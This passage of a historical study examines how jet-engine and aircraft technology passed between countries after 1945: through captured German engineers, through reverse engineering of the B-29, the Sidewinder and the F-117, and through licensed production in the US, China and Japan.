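| Power (horsepower) | 6,000 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
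| Weight (kg) | 3,000 | 1,700 | 2,900 |
| Compressor pressure ratio | 5.5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Fuel per horsepower-hour (kg) | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The table probably overstates the last step in fuel economy, because a witness told the CIA that some versions of the 022 had already reached 0.24 kilograms by the spring of 1951. Even so, the NK-12 was much more than an enlarged Jumo. Its gas entered the turbine 200 degrees hotter than in the TV-2, which Sobolev and Khazanov credit partly to a heat-resistant Nimonic-type alloy. A German named Bockermann designed the gearbox with Russian colleagues, and another, Enderlein, worked on the propeller. The last Germans left in late 1953, and Kuznetsov's Soviet team completed the testing and improvements, so both groups deserve credit for the engine.

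### What the CIA interviews can and cannot show

From 1950 the Soviet Union let the engine specialists go home in stages, and American intelligence collected accounts of their work. The declassified reports are strongest on things the witnesses had handled themselves. The CIA's *Turbojet and Turboprop Development Project at Zavod No. 2, Kuybyshev* (1953) includes details that drawings seldom record. It describes how one worker heated the turbine blade blanks while another set each one on a die, jiggled it until it fitted, pulled away the tongs and let the hammer fall. Fitters shaped the edges of compressor blades with files and emery paper because this was quicker than machining them. The report also lists test failures, such as blades that cracked from vibration and bearings that seized.

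The measurements are much less reliable. One witness put the 022's greatest diameter at 850 millimetres and another at 1,300. Sobolev and Khazanov, who quote Soviet ministry reports, give 1,050 for the TV-2. Both witnesses did correctly remember 14 compressor stages. The 1953 report notes that weights and dimensions were hard to recall.

Witnesses knew least about what happened outside the plant. The CIA's *German Engineers in the USSR* (1951) inferred that the Jumo 012 was in mass production because Plant No. 2 had received test orders that supposedly could only have come from a factory making it. The 1952 report repeated a rumour that Leningrad was to build the engine, but noted that nothing definite supported this. The 1953 report said the engine had been shipped to Kazan, but according to Sobolev and Khazanov, officials had cancelled it. The 1951 report also repeated Soviet statements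 that the BMW 003 powered the first jet fighters in Korea, although the MiG-15s there used engines derived from the Nene.

The reports also lagged behind events. The CIA's *TRDW-5 Turboprop Engine Development* (1953) describes a design office for German prisoners at Kuryakino, near Moscow, in mid-1948. Such reports alone could mislead an analyst about which engines Soviet pilots would soon fly, but they are good evidence of how the Germans worked and how little the Soviets told them.

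### How the Soviet Union isolated the Germans

The specialists could not leave the plant settlements, which had guarded checkpoints. They developed engines that other people then took over. The improved BMW 003 went to Kazan, Pavel Solovyev's design bureau later raised the TV-2's power, and the prisoners at Kuryakino were to hand their turboprop design to a Kazan factory that would build ten examples. When two 022 engines went to Moscow for flight tests in 1951, no German from Plant No. 2 went with them, and the team heard only rumours of the results.

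This separation caused problems. The Germans had found that graphite rings around the turbine wheels closed the gap between blades and casing and saved fuel. In September 1951, two engines of a later version arrived at Plant No. 2 with steel rings. The rings burnt in testing, to the Germans' delight, and the team replaced them with graphite ones. The builders of those engines had either not received the improvement or not understood why it mattered.

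Inside the plant, by contrast, Soviet engineers could learn from the Germans every day. In 1947 the authorities sent the entire graduating class of the engine department at the Kuibyshev Aviation Institute to Plant No. 2. Brandner later remembered them as excellent in theory but without practical experience. Several years of building and breaking engines could give them that experience. Kuznetsov, who became director in 1949, had already worked with Brandner in Ufa.

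The Soviets also shared knowledge with the Germans. Soviet officials gave them test reports on the Nene to help them reduce the 012's fuel use. The German group did not know lost-wax casting. At Kuryakino, a Soviet engineer who had studied the method in the United States for two years supervised trial castings of compressor blades.

In 1950, 241 engine specialists left Plant No. 2 with their families, while several hundred Germans stayed to work on the larger turboprop. Most of those who left had been kept isolated and did not know Soviet production plans, as the CIA's confusion over the Jumo 012 suggests, but they still had the knowledge they had gained themselves. Von Gersdorff (2004) notes in *Transfer of German Aeronautical Knowledge After 1945* that many German specialists who had gone abroad returned to West or East Germany after 1955 and used their experience there, which amounted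 to a second transfer.

### Oestrich and the French Atar

France began further behind than the Soviet Union. German occupation had kept its engine makers out of jet development, and Lasserre concludes that in 1944 they had no useful practical experience of it. Hermann Oestrich, who had led BMW's jet engine work, could supply that experience. Estimates of the size of his group range from 120 to 200 people. AeroVFR's *Autour de l'Atar* (2024) gives about 170, and All-Aero's *SNECMA Turbomeca Atar / M26 / Super Atar* (2025) gives about 200.

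French agents recruited Oestrich, whom the Americans had also offered work. AeroVFR describes a commando operation to bring his team out of the American zone after he had signed with the French. By September 1945 the group was at a former Dornier factory at Rickenbach, near Lake Constance in the French zone. The Atar engine takes its name from the initials of the Atelier Technique Aéronautique de Rickenbach.

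The French state paid for an engine that French industry could make itself. Hartmann reports in *Naissance d’un géant*, a history of the engine company SNECMA, that the five-year contract of 25 April 1946 called for a jet engine of about 20 kilonewtons and a set of manufacturing drawings in French. People from Alsace translated the drawings. By then the group had moved to Decize, in central France, after communication with SNECMA had proved difficult. The move brought the designers closer to the factories that were to make the parts, and young French engineers joined them there.

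The first Atar ran on 26 March 1948 and reached 17 kilonewtons of thrust on 5 April. By early 1949, according to Hartmann's comparison, it gave nearly as much thrust as the Nene for about the same fuel, and weighed 17 percent more. The Soviet 012B weighed 50 percent more than the Nene at similar thrust. Oestrich's much smaller team had come closer to the British engine, though this is not a clean comparison of France and the Soviet Union, because the Atar came from BMW and the 012 from Junkers.

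Like the Soviet teams, the Atar team could not bring good alloys with it. The first Atars used ordinary commercial steels and wore out quickly. According to *SNECMA Atar 101*, an online reference article, the engine did not pass a 150-hour endurance test until 1951. The article links the improvement to better materials. Meanwhile, French fighters used licence-built Nenes.

In 1950 SNECMA absorbed the group, which by then had 215 engineers, and made Oestrich its technical director. In 1955 French officials chose the Atar for the Vautour bomber and the Super Mystère fighter, although the aircraft makers had wanted Rolls-Royce engines, which they thought would help exports. Later versions powered the Mirage III, Mirage IV, Mirage F1, Étendard and Super Étendard. According to AeroVFR, more than 5,360 Atars were built between 1952 and 1994, with thrust rising from 17 to about 71 kilonewtons.

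Lasserre credits the Atar with returning SNECMA to the ranks of the world's leading engine designers. His book comes from people proud of that industry, and he invites historians to check it. The German contribution to French weapons remains poorly documented, which Huwart (1996), in *1944-1954*, attributes to scattered archives that are not equally open to researchers. Still, the Atar began with a German team, and the French state paid for its development for more than 25 years.

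### German engineers in the United States

The United States needed German engine designers less than France or the Soviet Union did. It had received Frank Whittle's British engine in 1941, and General Electric had developed the J33 from that work. General Electric and Westinghouse were also running their own axial engines before the war ended. So the German designers brought to America under Operation Paperclip joined an industry that already knew how to develop and mass-produce jets.

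Hans von Ohain designed the engine of the Heinkel He 178, which made the world's first turbojet flight in August 1939. In America he worked at the Air Force's laboratories in Ohio and later directed research there, but he did not lead the design of a production engine.

Anselm Franz, who had led the development of the Jumo 004, had a more visible effect. In 1951 he joined Lycoming, a maker of piston engines. His group there, which included several former Junkers colleagues, designed the T53, which powered the Bell "Huey" helicopter, and the larger T55, which powers the Chinook. It is much harder to name an American fighter engine of the 1940s that depended on captured German engineers.

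### Did whole teams work better than individuals?

The engineers supplied knowledge that could not be obtained from a finished engine. They knew how to enlarge a design, which faults to expect and how to test for them, and they could combine the methods of rival firms, as Brandner did with the combustion chamber. In France and at Plant No. 2, they also trained engineers who stayed after their teachers left.

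Some evidence suggests that this worked best when the group stayed together. The Kuryakino prisoners had help from several Soviet institutes, but a shortage of trained German engineers held them back, and their turboprop was still only a design in June 1948. That year, while Oestrich's group at SNECMA was running its first engine, French engineers at the company began a large turboprop without experience of such engines. Problems multiplied, and SNECMA abandoned it in 1949. The turboprop was more complicated than the Oestrich group's engine, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

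Other cases weaken the claim. The French firm Turboméca took on a German team under Friedrich Nallinger, formerly of Daimler-Benz. The team set out to build a turbojet of about 70 kilonewtons, more than three times the thrust of the Nene. Turboméca gave up the project around the end of 1949, and Nallinger left with part of the team. One of his deputies, Willy Syring, stayed and eventually became technical director, and Lasserre thinks the work prepared Turboméca for the small turbines it became known for. The director of Plant No. 2 complained that the two German offices there did not share their experience, and blamed "bourgeois competition". The authorities merged the offices in 1948.

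Individual engineers could achieve a lot where the recipient already had a working organisation. Brandner helped a factory that was already starting production, and Franz could rely on American suppliers, alloys and military customers. A whole team seems to have mattered more in France, which had factories with skilled workers but nobody who had taken a jet engine from design to production.

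## How much could be learned from captured hardware or published science?

The German specialists could answer questions about their engines. Soviet engineers had no American specialists to question when they copied the B-29 bomber and the Sidewinder missile by reverse engineering, which means taking an example apart to work out how to make it. These copies are evidence against the Defense Science Board's low opinion of reverse engineering, but the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft supports the Board's view. American engineers found a use for a Soviet physics book that Soviet industry had neglected.

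### The B-29 and the Tu-4

The B-29 Superfortress was the heaviest bomber of its time, and the programme cost the United States about $3 billion, more than the atomic bomb, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The United States refused every Soviet request for a B-29, but in 1944 four of them got into trouble after missions against Japan and came down in the Soviet Far East. One crashed, but the other three could still fly. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews. It later let them slip out through Iran but kept the aircraft.

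In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 exactly, and cancelled Tupolev's own long-range bomber. Tupolev thought his design could beat the B-29 in range and bomb load, but it was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. An exact copy also made engineering sense, because changing one part would have forced changes to others, and each change would have taken time.

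The fullest account of how the Soviet Union copied the B-29 is Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.*, by the museum curator Von Hardesty, who relied largely on the writings of Tupolev's colleague Leonid Kerber. Tupolev's team dismantled one B-29 in a Moscow hangar, kept a second whole for reference and kept flying the third. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 drawings. Later accounts often mistakenly give the number of drawings as 105,000. About 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes then shared the work.

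The B-29's standard skin was 1/16 of an inch thick, or 1.5875 millimetres, and Soviet mills could not roll sheet to that thickness. Using 1.8-millimetre sheet everywhere would have added 13 percent to the skin's weight and made the bomber too heavy. Soviet engineers instead worked out how much strength each part needed and chose sheet between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick. The finished Tu-4 weighed only about 1 percent more than the B-29. They could not have learned from measurements alone where thinner metal was safe, so even an "exact" copy needed people who already knew how to design a bomber.

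Tupolev used a Soviet engine and Soviet 23-millimetre cannon instead of copying the B-29's engine and machine guns. Soviet factories had built engines from the American firm Wright under licence for years, and the designer Arkady Shvetsov had a descendant of these that gave 2,300 horsepower, compared with 2,200 for the B-29's engine. Soviet industry could not make tyres as large as the B-29's, so agents bought them in the West as war surplus. Plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were especially hard to reproduce.

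The greatest surprise was the gun control system, which used analogue computers to let gunners in the pressurised cabin aim and fire turrets elsewhere on the aircraft. Western observers had thought Soviet industry could not copy it, but an engineer named Ivan Toropov did.

Kerber told Hardesty that popular stories, such as the one about the Soviets copying even the flak damage, were partly true. The team reproduced a repair patch and the exact interior paint so that the secret police could not accuse it of ignoring Stalin's order, but it changed less visible things as it saw fit.

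The first Tu-4 flew on 19 May 1947, less than two years after the order. CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, a 2001 report on Hardesty's research, splits that time into a year of design work and a year of production. Propellers ran out of control, de-icing equipment failed, landing gear jammed and engines caught fire, as they had on the early B-29s. The bomber became fully operational only in 1948 and 1949, four or five years after the B-29 first saw combat. By 1950 the Soviet Union had nine regiments of 32 aircraft, and factories built about 850. In October 1951 a Tu-4 dropped an atomic bomb in a test. But the design was already ageing, as the B-29's losses to MiG-15s over Korea showed.

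The copy of the B-29 probably mattered more to Soviet factories than to the air force. Thousands of workers learned new skills, and suppliers had to make alloys and instruments they had never made before. Tupolev had each ministry name a senior official who answered for late or faulty parts, and the Soviet space programme later adopted this arrangement. His bureau also went beyond the B-29 with the Tu-85, which first flew in January 1951, weighed over 50 percent more and had nearly double the range. The Soviet Union cancelled it in favour of the faster Tu-95. Building Tupolev's own bomber instead might have taught the industry some of this too, but engineers would have had no American electronics to copy.

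### The Sidewinder and the K-13

In September 1958, Chinese and Taiwanese pilots were fighting over the Taiwan Strait. China's MiG-17s flew higher and faster than Taiwan's American-made Sabres, which often could not get within gun range, according to The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*. The United States rushed in the Sidewinder, a small missile that steers toward an engine's heat, and on 24 September Taiwanese pilots used it to score the first guided-missile kills. Four days later, a Sidewinder lodged in a MiG-17 without exploding. The pilot flew home with it, and after some pressure China passed a captured missile on to Moscow.

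The Soviet copy, the K-13, entered limited service in 1960, according to Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024). An improved version followed in 1962 and went into mass production.

Air & Space Magazine's *Sidewinder* gives a different account, in which the Soviets worked from stolen plans and copied the missile so closely that even the part numbers matched. Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who spied for Moscow, did pass on information about the missile. But the known Soviet accounts all credit the missile obtained from China, and none mentions plans. The part numbers could have come from either the plans or the missile, because manufacturers often mark them on parts. Soviet engineers may have had both, which would make the K-13 weaker evidence of how much can be learned from captured hardware alone.

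Much of the Sidewinder's clever design was in mechanical parts that an engineer could hold and test. A mirror in the nose focuses the target's heat on a detector. The mirror spins, so it acts as a gyroscope and keeps pointing the same way while the missile turns. When the target drifts to one side, electromagnets push the mirror after it, with a force that grows with the speed of the drift. The missile moves its fins in proportion to that force, so it heads for where the target will be. Small notched wheels on the tail fins spin in the airstream and damp any rolling. Soviet designers' own seekers were much larger, and their steering and stabilisation were worse.

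The missile was also simple. MiGFlug's *Comment un Sidewinder défectueux a armé les Soviétiques*, a blog post from a company that sells flights in fighter jets, puts the early version at roughly two dozen moving parts. *Freedoms Flying Snake*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, credits the Sidewinder's long American career to this simplicity and to its room for growth. Simplicity also helped the copiers. A Sidewinder is 127 millimetres across and works once, for less than a minute, so its metal does not have to last thousands of hours like a turbine blade's. Americans who examined captured K-13s found that they could swap parts between the K-13 and the Sidewinder and both would still work.

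The copy was imperfect, and the mass-produced version's seeker took about 22 seconds to settle, twice as long as the first Soviet version's. Still, Gennady Sokolovskiy, later chief engineer of Vympel, the bureau that made the copy, called the Sidewinder "a university offering a course in missile construction technology". Toropov, who had copied the B-29's gun controls, headed Vympel at the time. By the end of the 1960s the bureau was working on a version with a cooled, more sensitive seeker, roughly equal to a newer American Sidewinder.

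### The wreck of the F-117

The F-117 was an American attack aircraft that reflected very little radar. Serbian air defences shot one down in March 1999, on the third night of NATO's air campaign, according to Air Force Materiel Command, the US Air Force's logistics and development arm. Belgrade's aviation museum displays the left wing, cockpit canopy, ejection seat and radio, according to Kompas (2011), an Indonesian news outlet. Large pieces therefore stayed in Serbia, where foreigners could see them.

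How much China obtained is far less certain. The best-known claim comes from Davor Domazet-Lošo, Croatia's military chief of staff during the war, who told the Associated Press (2011) that intelligence reports had described Chinese agents buying parts from local farmers. He believed that China had used the parts to reverse-engineer stealth technology. The interview appeared less than two weeks after China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, first flew, when a link between the parts and the new jet made an attractive story. A senior Serbian military official confirmed only that souvenir collectors had taken pieces and that some had reached "foreign military attaches", without naming a country. Neither China's defence ministry nor the Pentagon commented.

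The account of Russian access is more specific. According to Surf Wiki, an open online encyclopedia, the Yugoslav government announced on 2 April 1999 that it would hand over pieces of the wreckage to Russia, and Russian officials later confirmed that they had examined it. Gilli and Gilli, in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, mention only in passing that both Russia and China examined the wreckage extensively.

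Anyone could learn the F-117's shape from photographs. Its tilted flat panels reflect most of a radar's signal away from the radar. To design an aircraft of a different size and purpose, a rival would need a way to calculate a new shape, and the wreck showed only the F-117's own. The wreck also contained samples of the radar-absorbing coating and of the non-metallic honeycomb in the wing edges, which a laboratory could analyse. But a sample does not show how workers applied the coating evenly over a whole aircraft, or how mechanics kept it in repair.

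Tiny faults also matter much more in a stealth aircraft than in a bomber like the Tu-4. Gilli and Gilli note that a couple of imperfectly tightened fasteners can make a stealth fighter visible to radar, and that radar can detect ever smaller flaws as sensors improve. Radar-absorbing coatings can also cause trouble in flight. Lockheed lost a U-2 spy plane and its pilot in a test after engineers added such material to the aircraft. Stealthy shapes also fly badly and need software to keep them under control. Gilli and Gilli suggest that software problems may explain why the J-20 has small extra wings near the nose, which make it easier to detect.

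The J-20 first flew twelve years after the shootdown, and its curved body looks little like the F-117's. By then China had also stolen data on American stealth aircraft by hacking, so the J-20 can't be used to judge how much China learned from the wreck alone.

### Ufimtsev's book

The mathematics behind the F-117 came partly from a book published in Moscow. In *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962), the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how the edges of an object scatter radio waves. The book was openly on sale, and its summary recommended it to physicists, radio engineers and students of antennas.

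Engineers measure a radar echo by its radar cross-section, roughly the size of a metal ball that would send back the same signal. For a flat panel of area *A* that squarely faces a radar of wavelength *λ*, the formula is:

radar cross-section = 4π*A*² / *λ*²

Under the physical optics approximation, a square panel one metre on each side has a radar cross-section of about 14,000 square metres when it faces a radar with a three-centimetre wavelength. Tilting the panel by 30 degrees reduces this to about one square metre at most. The remaining echo comes mainly from the panel's edges.

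Physical optics predicts the edge echo badly. It treats each point on a surface as part of an endless flat sheet, calculates the electric currents that the radar wave drives there, and adds up the waves those currents send back. Near an edge the sheet stops and the currents differ. Ufimtsev started from an exact solution that already existed for a wave striking a wedge, subtracted the currents that physical optics already counts, and so isolated the edge's own contribution:

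total echo = echo from the surfaces + echo from the edges

The two parts can partly cancel, so the sum has to account for the timing of the waves as well as their strength. Ufimtsev compared the results with rigorous theory and with experiments.

The US Air Force had the book translated in 1971. Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed, read the translation and saw that it could be used to calculate the radar echo of a whole aircraft, according to Encyclopedia.pub. *Pytor Ufimtsev*, a biographical page on a personal website, adds that Overholser turned the theory into a computer program within months. The program treated an aircraft as a set of flat panels and edges, because 1970s computers could not handle curved surfaces well. This is why the F-117 has a faceted shape. Northrop later used Ufimtsev's work in designing the B-2 bomber. These accounts are brief and second-hand, and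 they do not show how far Lockheed would have got without the book.

Soviet industry largely ignored the theory. In 1962 neither country could have done much with it, because adding up the radar echoes of a whole aircraft by hand was hardly practical and no flight computer could have kept such an awkward shape in the air. By the time Overholser read the translation, American firms had the computers. They also had a military customer, because in a war American aircraft would have had to get past the dense Soviet radar network, while the Soviet Union was more concerned with detecting intruders. The censors who let the book appear presumably saw no military use for it, and they were right about what anyone could have built in 1962.

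### When an object or a paper was enough

Copying went fastest where engineers could see from the object itself what made it work. They could learn most of the Sidewinder's design from the shapes of its parts and the way they moved. The Nene's turbine blades were harder to copy because their heat treatment was hidden. Much of the knowledge behind the F-117 was in Lockheed's programs, test results and workshop routines, not in the aircraft.

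The copier's own industry mattered as much. Tupolev had been designing bombers since well before the war, Soviet factories knew Wright engines, and the air regiment that took over one of the B-29s already flew 32 other American bombers. China had a weaker industrial base and took longer to copy the K-13 missile. The Soviet Union transferred the technology in 1962 as part of a deal for MiG-21 fighters, but China did not complete successful tests of its own version until 1967. Soviet engineers had needed about two years to copy the American original without its makers' help. The Sino-Soviet split and the Cultural Revolution may account for some of the difference.

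Copiers also did better when an approximate copy was good enough. A bomber that is 1 percent too heavy can still deliver an atomic bomb, but a stealth aircraft with a badly fitted panel may lose the low radar visibility that justified its cost.

A published theory is useful only to someone who has a problem it can solve and the means to apply it. Any country could obtain Ufimtsev's book from 1962 onward, and American professors were publishing technical insights about stealth from the 1980s. Yet some thirty years after the B-2 appeared, Gilli and Gilli wrote that no other country had fielded a bomber like it.

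## How much did licensed production teach the buyer?

The Defense Science Board ranked licences with extensive teaching near the top of its list, but how much a licensee learns also depends on the work it does. A firm that builds engines from the seller's kits learns to assemble and test them, while one that makes the parts must also master alloys, casting and machining, and find out why its own parts fail inspection. Neither job requires choosing the shape of a blade, so a firm can build a licensed engine for years without learning to design a new one.

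### Whittle's engine in America

In April 1941 General Henry "Hap" Arnold, chief of the US Army Air Corps, visited Britain and saw the aircraft that was about to make the first British jet flight. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, had designed its engine. Britain feared invasion and agreed to share the engine if the Americans kept it secret. An American major carried a set of drawings from London manacled to his wrist, according to *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of the US government's Langley aeronautical laboratory. One of Whittle's engines and the drawings of his production model, the W.2B, reached General Electric (GE) on 1 October 1941, according to the National Air and Space Museum's *Whittle W.1X Turbojet Engine*.

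GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, first ran its version, the I-A, on 18 April 1942, six and a half months later. *The U.S. Enters the Jet Age* (Kennedy, 2019) and Mass Moments' *G.E. Engineers Test Jet Engine* both give that date, but GE Aerospace's *The turbojet engine that launched the U.S., GE into the jet age* gives 18 March. In October 1942 two I-As powered the first flight of an American jet, the Bell XP-59A.

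GE was ready to build a turbojet because it already made turbosuperchargers, in which a piston engine's exhaust gas spins a turbine that drives a centrifugal compressor, feeding the engine more air at high altitude. GE had been supplying them for American bombers and fighters, so its engineers knew how to keep a small turbine working in very hot gas and how to make a fast-spinning compressor disc. A turbojet also has a compressor and a turbine, with a combustor between them. GE had no stake in piston engines, and the company's histories differ on how much that mattered. Gorham (2019), in *Testing... Testing... 1, 2, 3*, writes that officials passed over the established engine makers because those firms might oppose an unorthodox machine. GE Aerospace writes that Arnold wanted Pratt & Whitney and Wright to keep mass-producing piston engines.

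Even so, the GE team had trouble at the start. Joseph Sorota, a worker on the team, told GE that their wrenches did not fit the British nuts and bolts, so they ground the wrenches wider. The engineers then adapted the design to American production methods, strengthened the compressor disc, added automatic controls and found better alloys for the turbine blades. In June 1942 Whittle came to Lynn for several weeks under the name "Whitely". He brought updated drawings and helped the team deal with overheated exhaust.

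Britain had given the same W.2B design to the car maker Rover, and *Frank Whittle's W2B Turbojet*, by Jones (2013), compares Rover's effort with GE's. Rover had its contract from 1940 but did not receive the basic layout until early 1941, and some of the drawings that GE received that October were still incomplete. Rover set up new factories in northern England, away from German bombers, with many very young staff. Its contract forbade it to change the aerodynamic design, and it quarrelled with Whittle. He had proposed skewing the turbine blades by five degrees, a change that finally gave the engine its planned thrust when Rover adopted it in March 1943, almost two years later. Rover had received the proposal along with many others and had not recognised which one mattered.

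GE was free to change whatever it liked, but it also had trouble producing the engine on time and to specification. Whittle's layout reversed the flow of hot gas inside the combustion chambers, which were very hard to make. The British and American production engines gave the same thrust, 1,600 pounds (about 7 kilonewtons). Engineers in both countries did better once they abandoned Whittle's layout. Rover had quietly designed a version with a straight path for the gas, which Rolls-Royce developed into the 2,000-pound Derwent. GE designed the 3,750-pound I-40, also with a straight path, and flew it in June 1944, less than three years after receiving the British drawings.

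Secrecy kept most other American engineers from learning anything. Langley's researchers worked until March 1943 on an inferior kind of jet, in which a piston engine drove a fan inside a duct, and heard nothing concrete about turbojets until that summer. At the aircraft maker Northrop, Vladimir Pavlecka had been working on a jet engine since 1940. *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1982) reports that when Whittle visited in 1942, he assumed Pavlecka had all the British reports and accused him of lying when he said he had none. British firms were also poorly informed about each other's work. Ernest Hives, who ran Rolls-Royce, remarked that with so much information going to America, "we might at least give it to one another". Britain set up a committee in late 1941 to share information among the firms, and Jones links it to the disclosure to GE.

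### The Nene and the Sapphire

After the war, American firms bought licences for finished British engines. Pratt & Whitney licensed the Nene, which Britain also sold to Moscow, and built 1,139 as the J42, according to *Rolls-Royce Nene*, an online reference article. The J42 powered the Navy's Grumman Panther, which fought in Korea from 1950. The firm then built the J48, its version of the Nene's successor, the Tay.

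In 1950 Curtiss-Wright bought the American rights to the Sapphire, a new axial engine from the British firm Armstrong Siddeley. Time reported a price of "several millions" and a thrust of 7,200 pounds (32 kilonewtons), about 1,000 pounds more than Pratt & Whitney's improved Nene. The two companies also agreed to exchange research and technical information for seven years, so Curtiss-Wright had access to far more than drawings.

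The US Air Force wanted the engine, which it called the J65, for Republic's F-84F fighter-bomber. The contract called for the first aircraft in December 1951, but the Air Force accepted the first two a year later, with a version of the engine it had long considered obsolescent. Republic was soon building three airframes a day and storing them until a satisfactory engine arrived. The first squadron with usable J65s became operational in May 1954. Engine failures grounded the whole fleet early in 1955, and some engines then went out in heavy rain because of faulty compressor shrouds.

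Curtiss-Wright found it harder than expected to adapt the British design to American production. The engine gained weight, which hurt its performance. Until April 1952 the company also lacked machine tools, because the government had sent them to higher-priority programmes. Scranton (2011), in *Mastering failure*, puts much of the blame on the firm, which had made piston engines for decades and "spectacularly botched the project". The Pentagon eventually moved the work to Buick, a division of General Motors, which made adequate engines in the mid-1950s, but by then they were obsolete.

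Airframe problems also delayed the F-84F. Only three presses in the United States could forge its aluminium wing parts, and another aircraft had priority on them. In mid-1953 the Air Force still judged the tail unfit for combat flying. Republic had also expected to reuse 55 percent of the tooling from its previous model, the F-84E, but managed only 15 percent, although it had designed both aircraft.

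Pratt & Whitney had no more wartime jet experience than Curtiss-Wright, so a background in piston engines cannot explain why Pratt & Whitney succeeded with the Nene and Curtiss-Wright failed with the Sapphire. The Nene was easier to take over because it had been running since October 1944 and its centrifugal compressor was simpler to make than the Sapphire's axial one. Pratt & Whitney also began in peacetime, while Curtiss-Wright had to compete for tools during the Korean War. Two cases are too few to separate these causes from bad management. But the Sapphire worked well in Britain, and Curtiss-Wright had the drawings and the designers' help, so the difficulty was in American factories.

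### China's Spey

China's licence for the Rolls-Royce Spey is the best-known case of a slow transfer. The Spey Mk 202, a 1960s turbofan that powered Britain's Phantom fighters, was ageing by the 1970s but was still a generation ahead of anything Chinese factories could make. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) dates the deal to 1975, while Holderness and colleagues date the sale of the rights and machinery to 1976. The Xian Aero-Engine Company acquired lathes, milling and broaching machines, and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short courses. Observers expected Chinese production to take about ten years.

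The Chinese side agreed to assemble only ten engines, four from parts made in Xian and six from Rolls-Royce kits. It planned to take a few samples apart, study them and then produce the engine on its own. Rolls-Royce sent advisers to Xian, but their hosts kept them out of the production areas and came to their hotels to ask questions. The advisers were baffled and told the Chinese that a factory masters an engine by building it in series.

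Cheung and colleagues conclude that Chinese engineers gained useful insights into the Spey's technology but learned little about how to build it. In 1980 China proposed that the two sides develop an improved Spey together, and Rolls-Royce declined because it saw no market for one. China changed its approach only in the second half of the 1990s, when it agreed to work more closely with Rolls-Royce. The dates for what followed depend on what one counts as success:

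| Date | Event | Years after the 1975 deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Joint factory with Rolls-Royce for civilian engine parts | 21 |
| 2001 | Rolls-Royce sells 90 reconditioned Speys, and reportedly agrees again to Chinese production | 26 |
| 2003 | China certifies its version, the WS-9 Qinling | 28 |
| Late 2000s | Serial production, according to Cheung and colleagues | More than 30 |
| 2013 | First "homegrown" engines, according to Holderness and colleagues | 38 |

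The last two dates conflict less than they seem to. Holderness and colleagues also write that production took 30 years to start instead of 10, which would be about 2006, counting from their date of 1976. The WS-9 therefore probably entered serial production in the second half of the 2000s, and 2013 may be when the factory no longer needed foreign parts. On any of these dates, the transfer took roughly three times as long as planned. It succeeded only after renewed British help, and Holderness and colleagues credit Rolls-Royce's tooling and manufacturing support even for the 2013 engines.

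Secrecy in Xian was only one of the causes. China's leaders gave nuclear weapons and missiles priority over aircraft, the Cultural Revolution disrupted the industry, and military budgets fell sharply in the 1980s. According to a 1992 headline that Cheung and colleagues cite, the Xian company lacked business at home. Even with a good licence, a factory cannot learn by repetition if it has no orders. The Soviet factories that copied the Nene without a licence had a much simpler engine to make, but their government also wanted thousands of them at once.

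In the 1950s the Soviet Union licensed jet engines to China, supplied blueprints and production equipment, and trained many Chinese engineers. Much of that training was unfinished when the two countries fell out in 1960, and for years afterwards Chinese engineers managed only modest changes to the Soviet designs.

### The Su-27 and the J-11

By the 1990s China had money and Russia's aircraft industry was desperate for customers. In 1995 the two countries agreed that the Shenyang Aircraft Corporation would assemble and eventually manufacture the Su-27, a leading Soviet fighter, as the J-11. Holderness and colleagues report that Russia supplied entire assembly lines of surplus machine tools, and that this time foreign advisers worked in the factory alongside Chinese engineers. Shenyang built about 100 aircraft under the agreement. Its engineers struggled at first with the manufacturing methods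 and with managing such a complex job, but by the early 2000s the plant had reached its maximum production rate.

During negotiations over a second batch, the Russians discovered that Shenyang was secretly reverse engineering the aircraft as the J-11B. Moscow demanded that China stop and promise not to do it again. Beijing answered that the J-11B was a new aircraft, with better avionics, composite materials and more advanced weapons. This was partly true, since Shenyang had gone beyond duplication, but it had started from an airframe that Russia had licensed. China then produced the J-15, a copy of the naval Su-33, from a prototype bought in Ukraine, and apparently developed the J-16 from the Su-30. The governments settled the dispute in the early 2010s and resumed large arms deals. In 2019 Yevgeny Livadny, who handled intellectual property at the Russian state corporation Rostec, was still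 complaining publicly about Chinese copies of Russian engines and aircraft.

Under the licence, China learned to build the airframe but not the engine. Its J-11 fighters flew on Russian AL-31 engines, and Russia agreed to build a plant where China could repair them. Chinese purchases from Russia shifted from whole aircraft to engines. Using trade data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Holderness and colleagues count 4 AL-31Fs in 2001 and 45 a year by 2011. China was developing its own engine, the WS-10, but ten years after mastering the airframe it still depended on Russia for engines.

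Russia earned income when its own air force was buying almost nothing, and it may have thought it could not afford to refuse. It gave up a great deal in return. Cheung and colleagues judge that access to former Soviet technology may have advanced parts of China's defence industry by a generation or more.

### Japan from overhaul to the F-2

Japan had used foreign licences more successfully, starting from almost nothing. Wartime bombing had destroyed many of its aircraft factories, and the Allies banned aircraft production from 1945 until April 1952, by which time the experienced staff had retired or gone into other work. *Transfers of United States Aerospace Technology to Japan* (Hall and Johnson, 1970) describes how the industry restarted by repairing and overhauling aircraft for the American and Japanese air forces. From about 1954 it also built American designs, first the F-86F fighter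 and the T-33A trainer and later the supersonic F-104J. Japanese firms built 1,422 aircraft between 1952 and 1964. During the same years they designed two small jet trainers and a jet engine, the J-3, and by the late 1960s they were selling a Japanese-designed airliner, the YS-11, in the United States.

Japan therefore did the jobs in a useful order. Its mechanics learned from overhaul work how parts wore out before its factories had to make them. Steady government orders kept production going, and engineers could try out their own ideas on small, forgiving aircraft.

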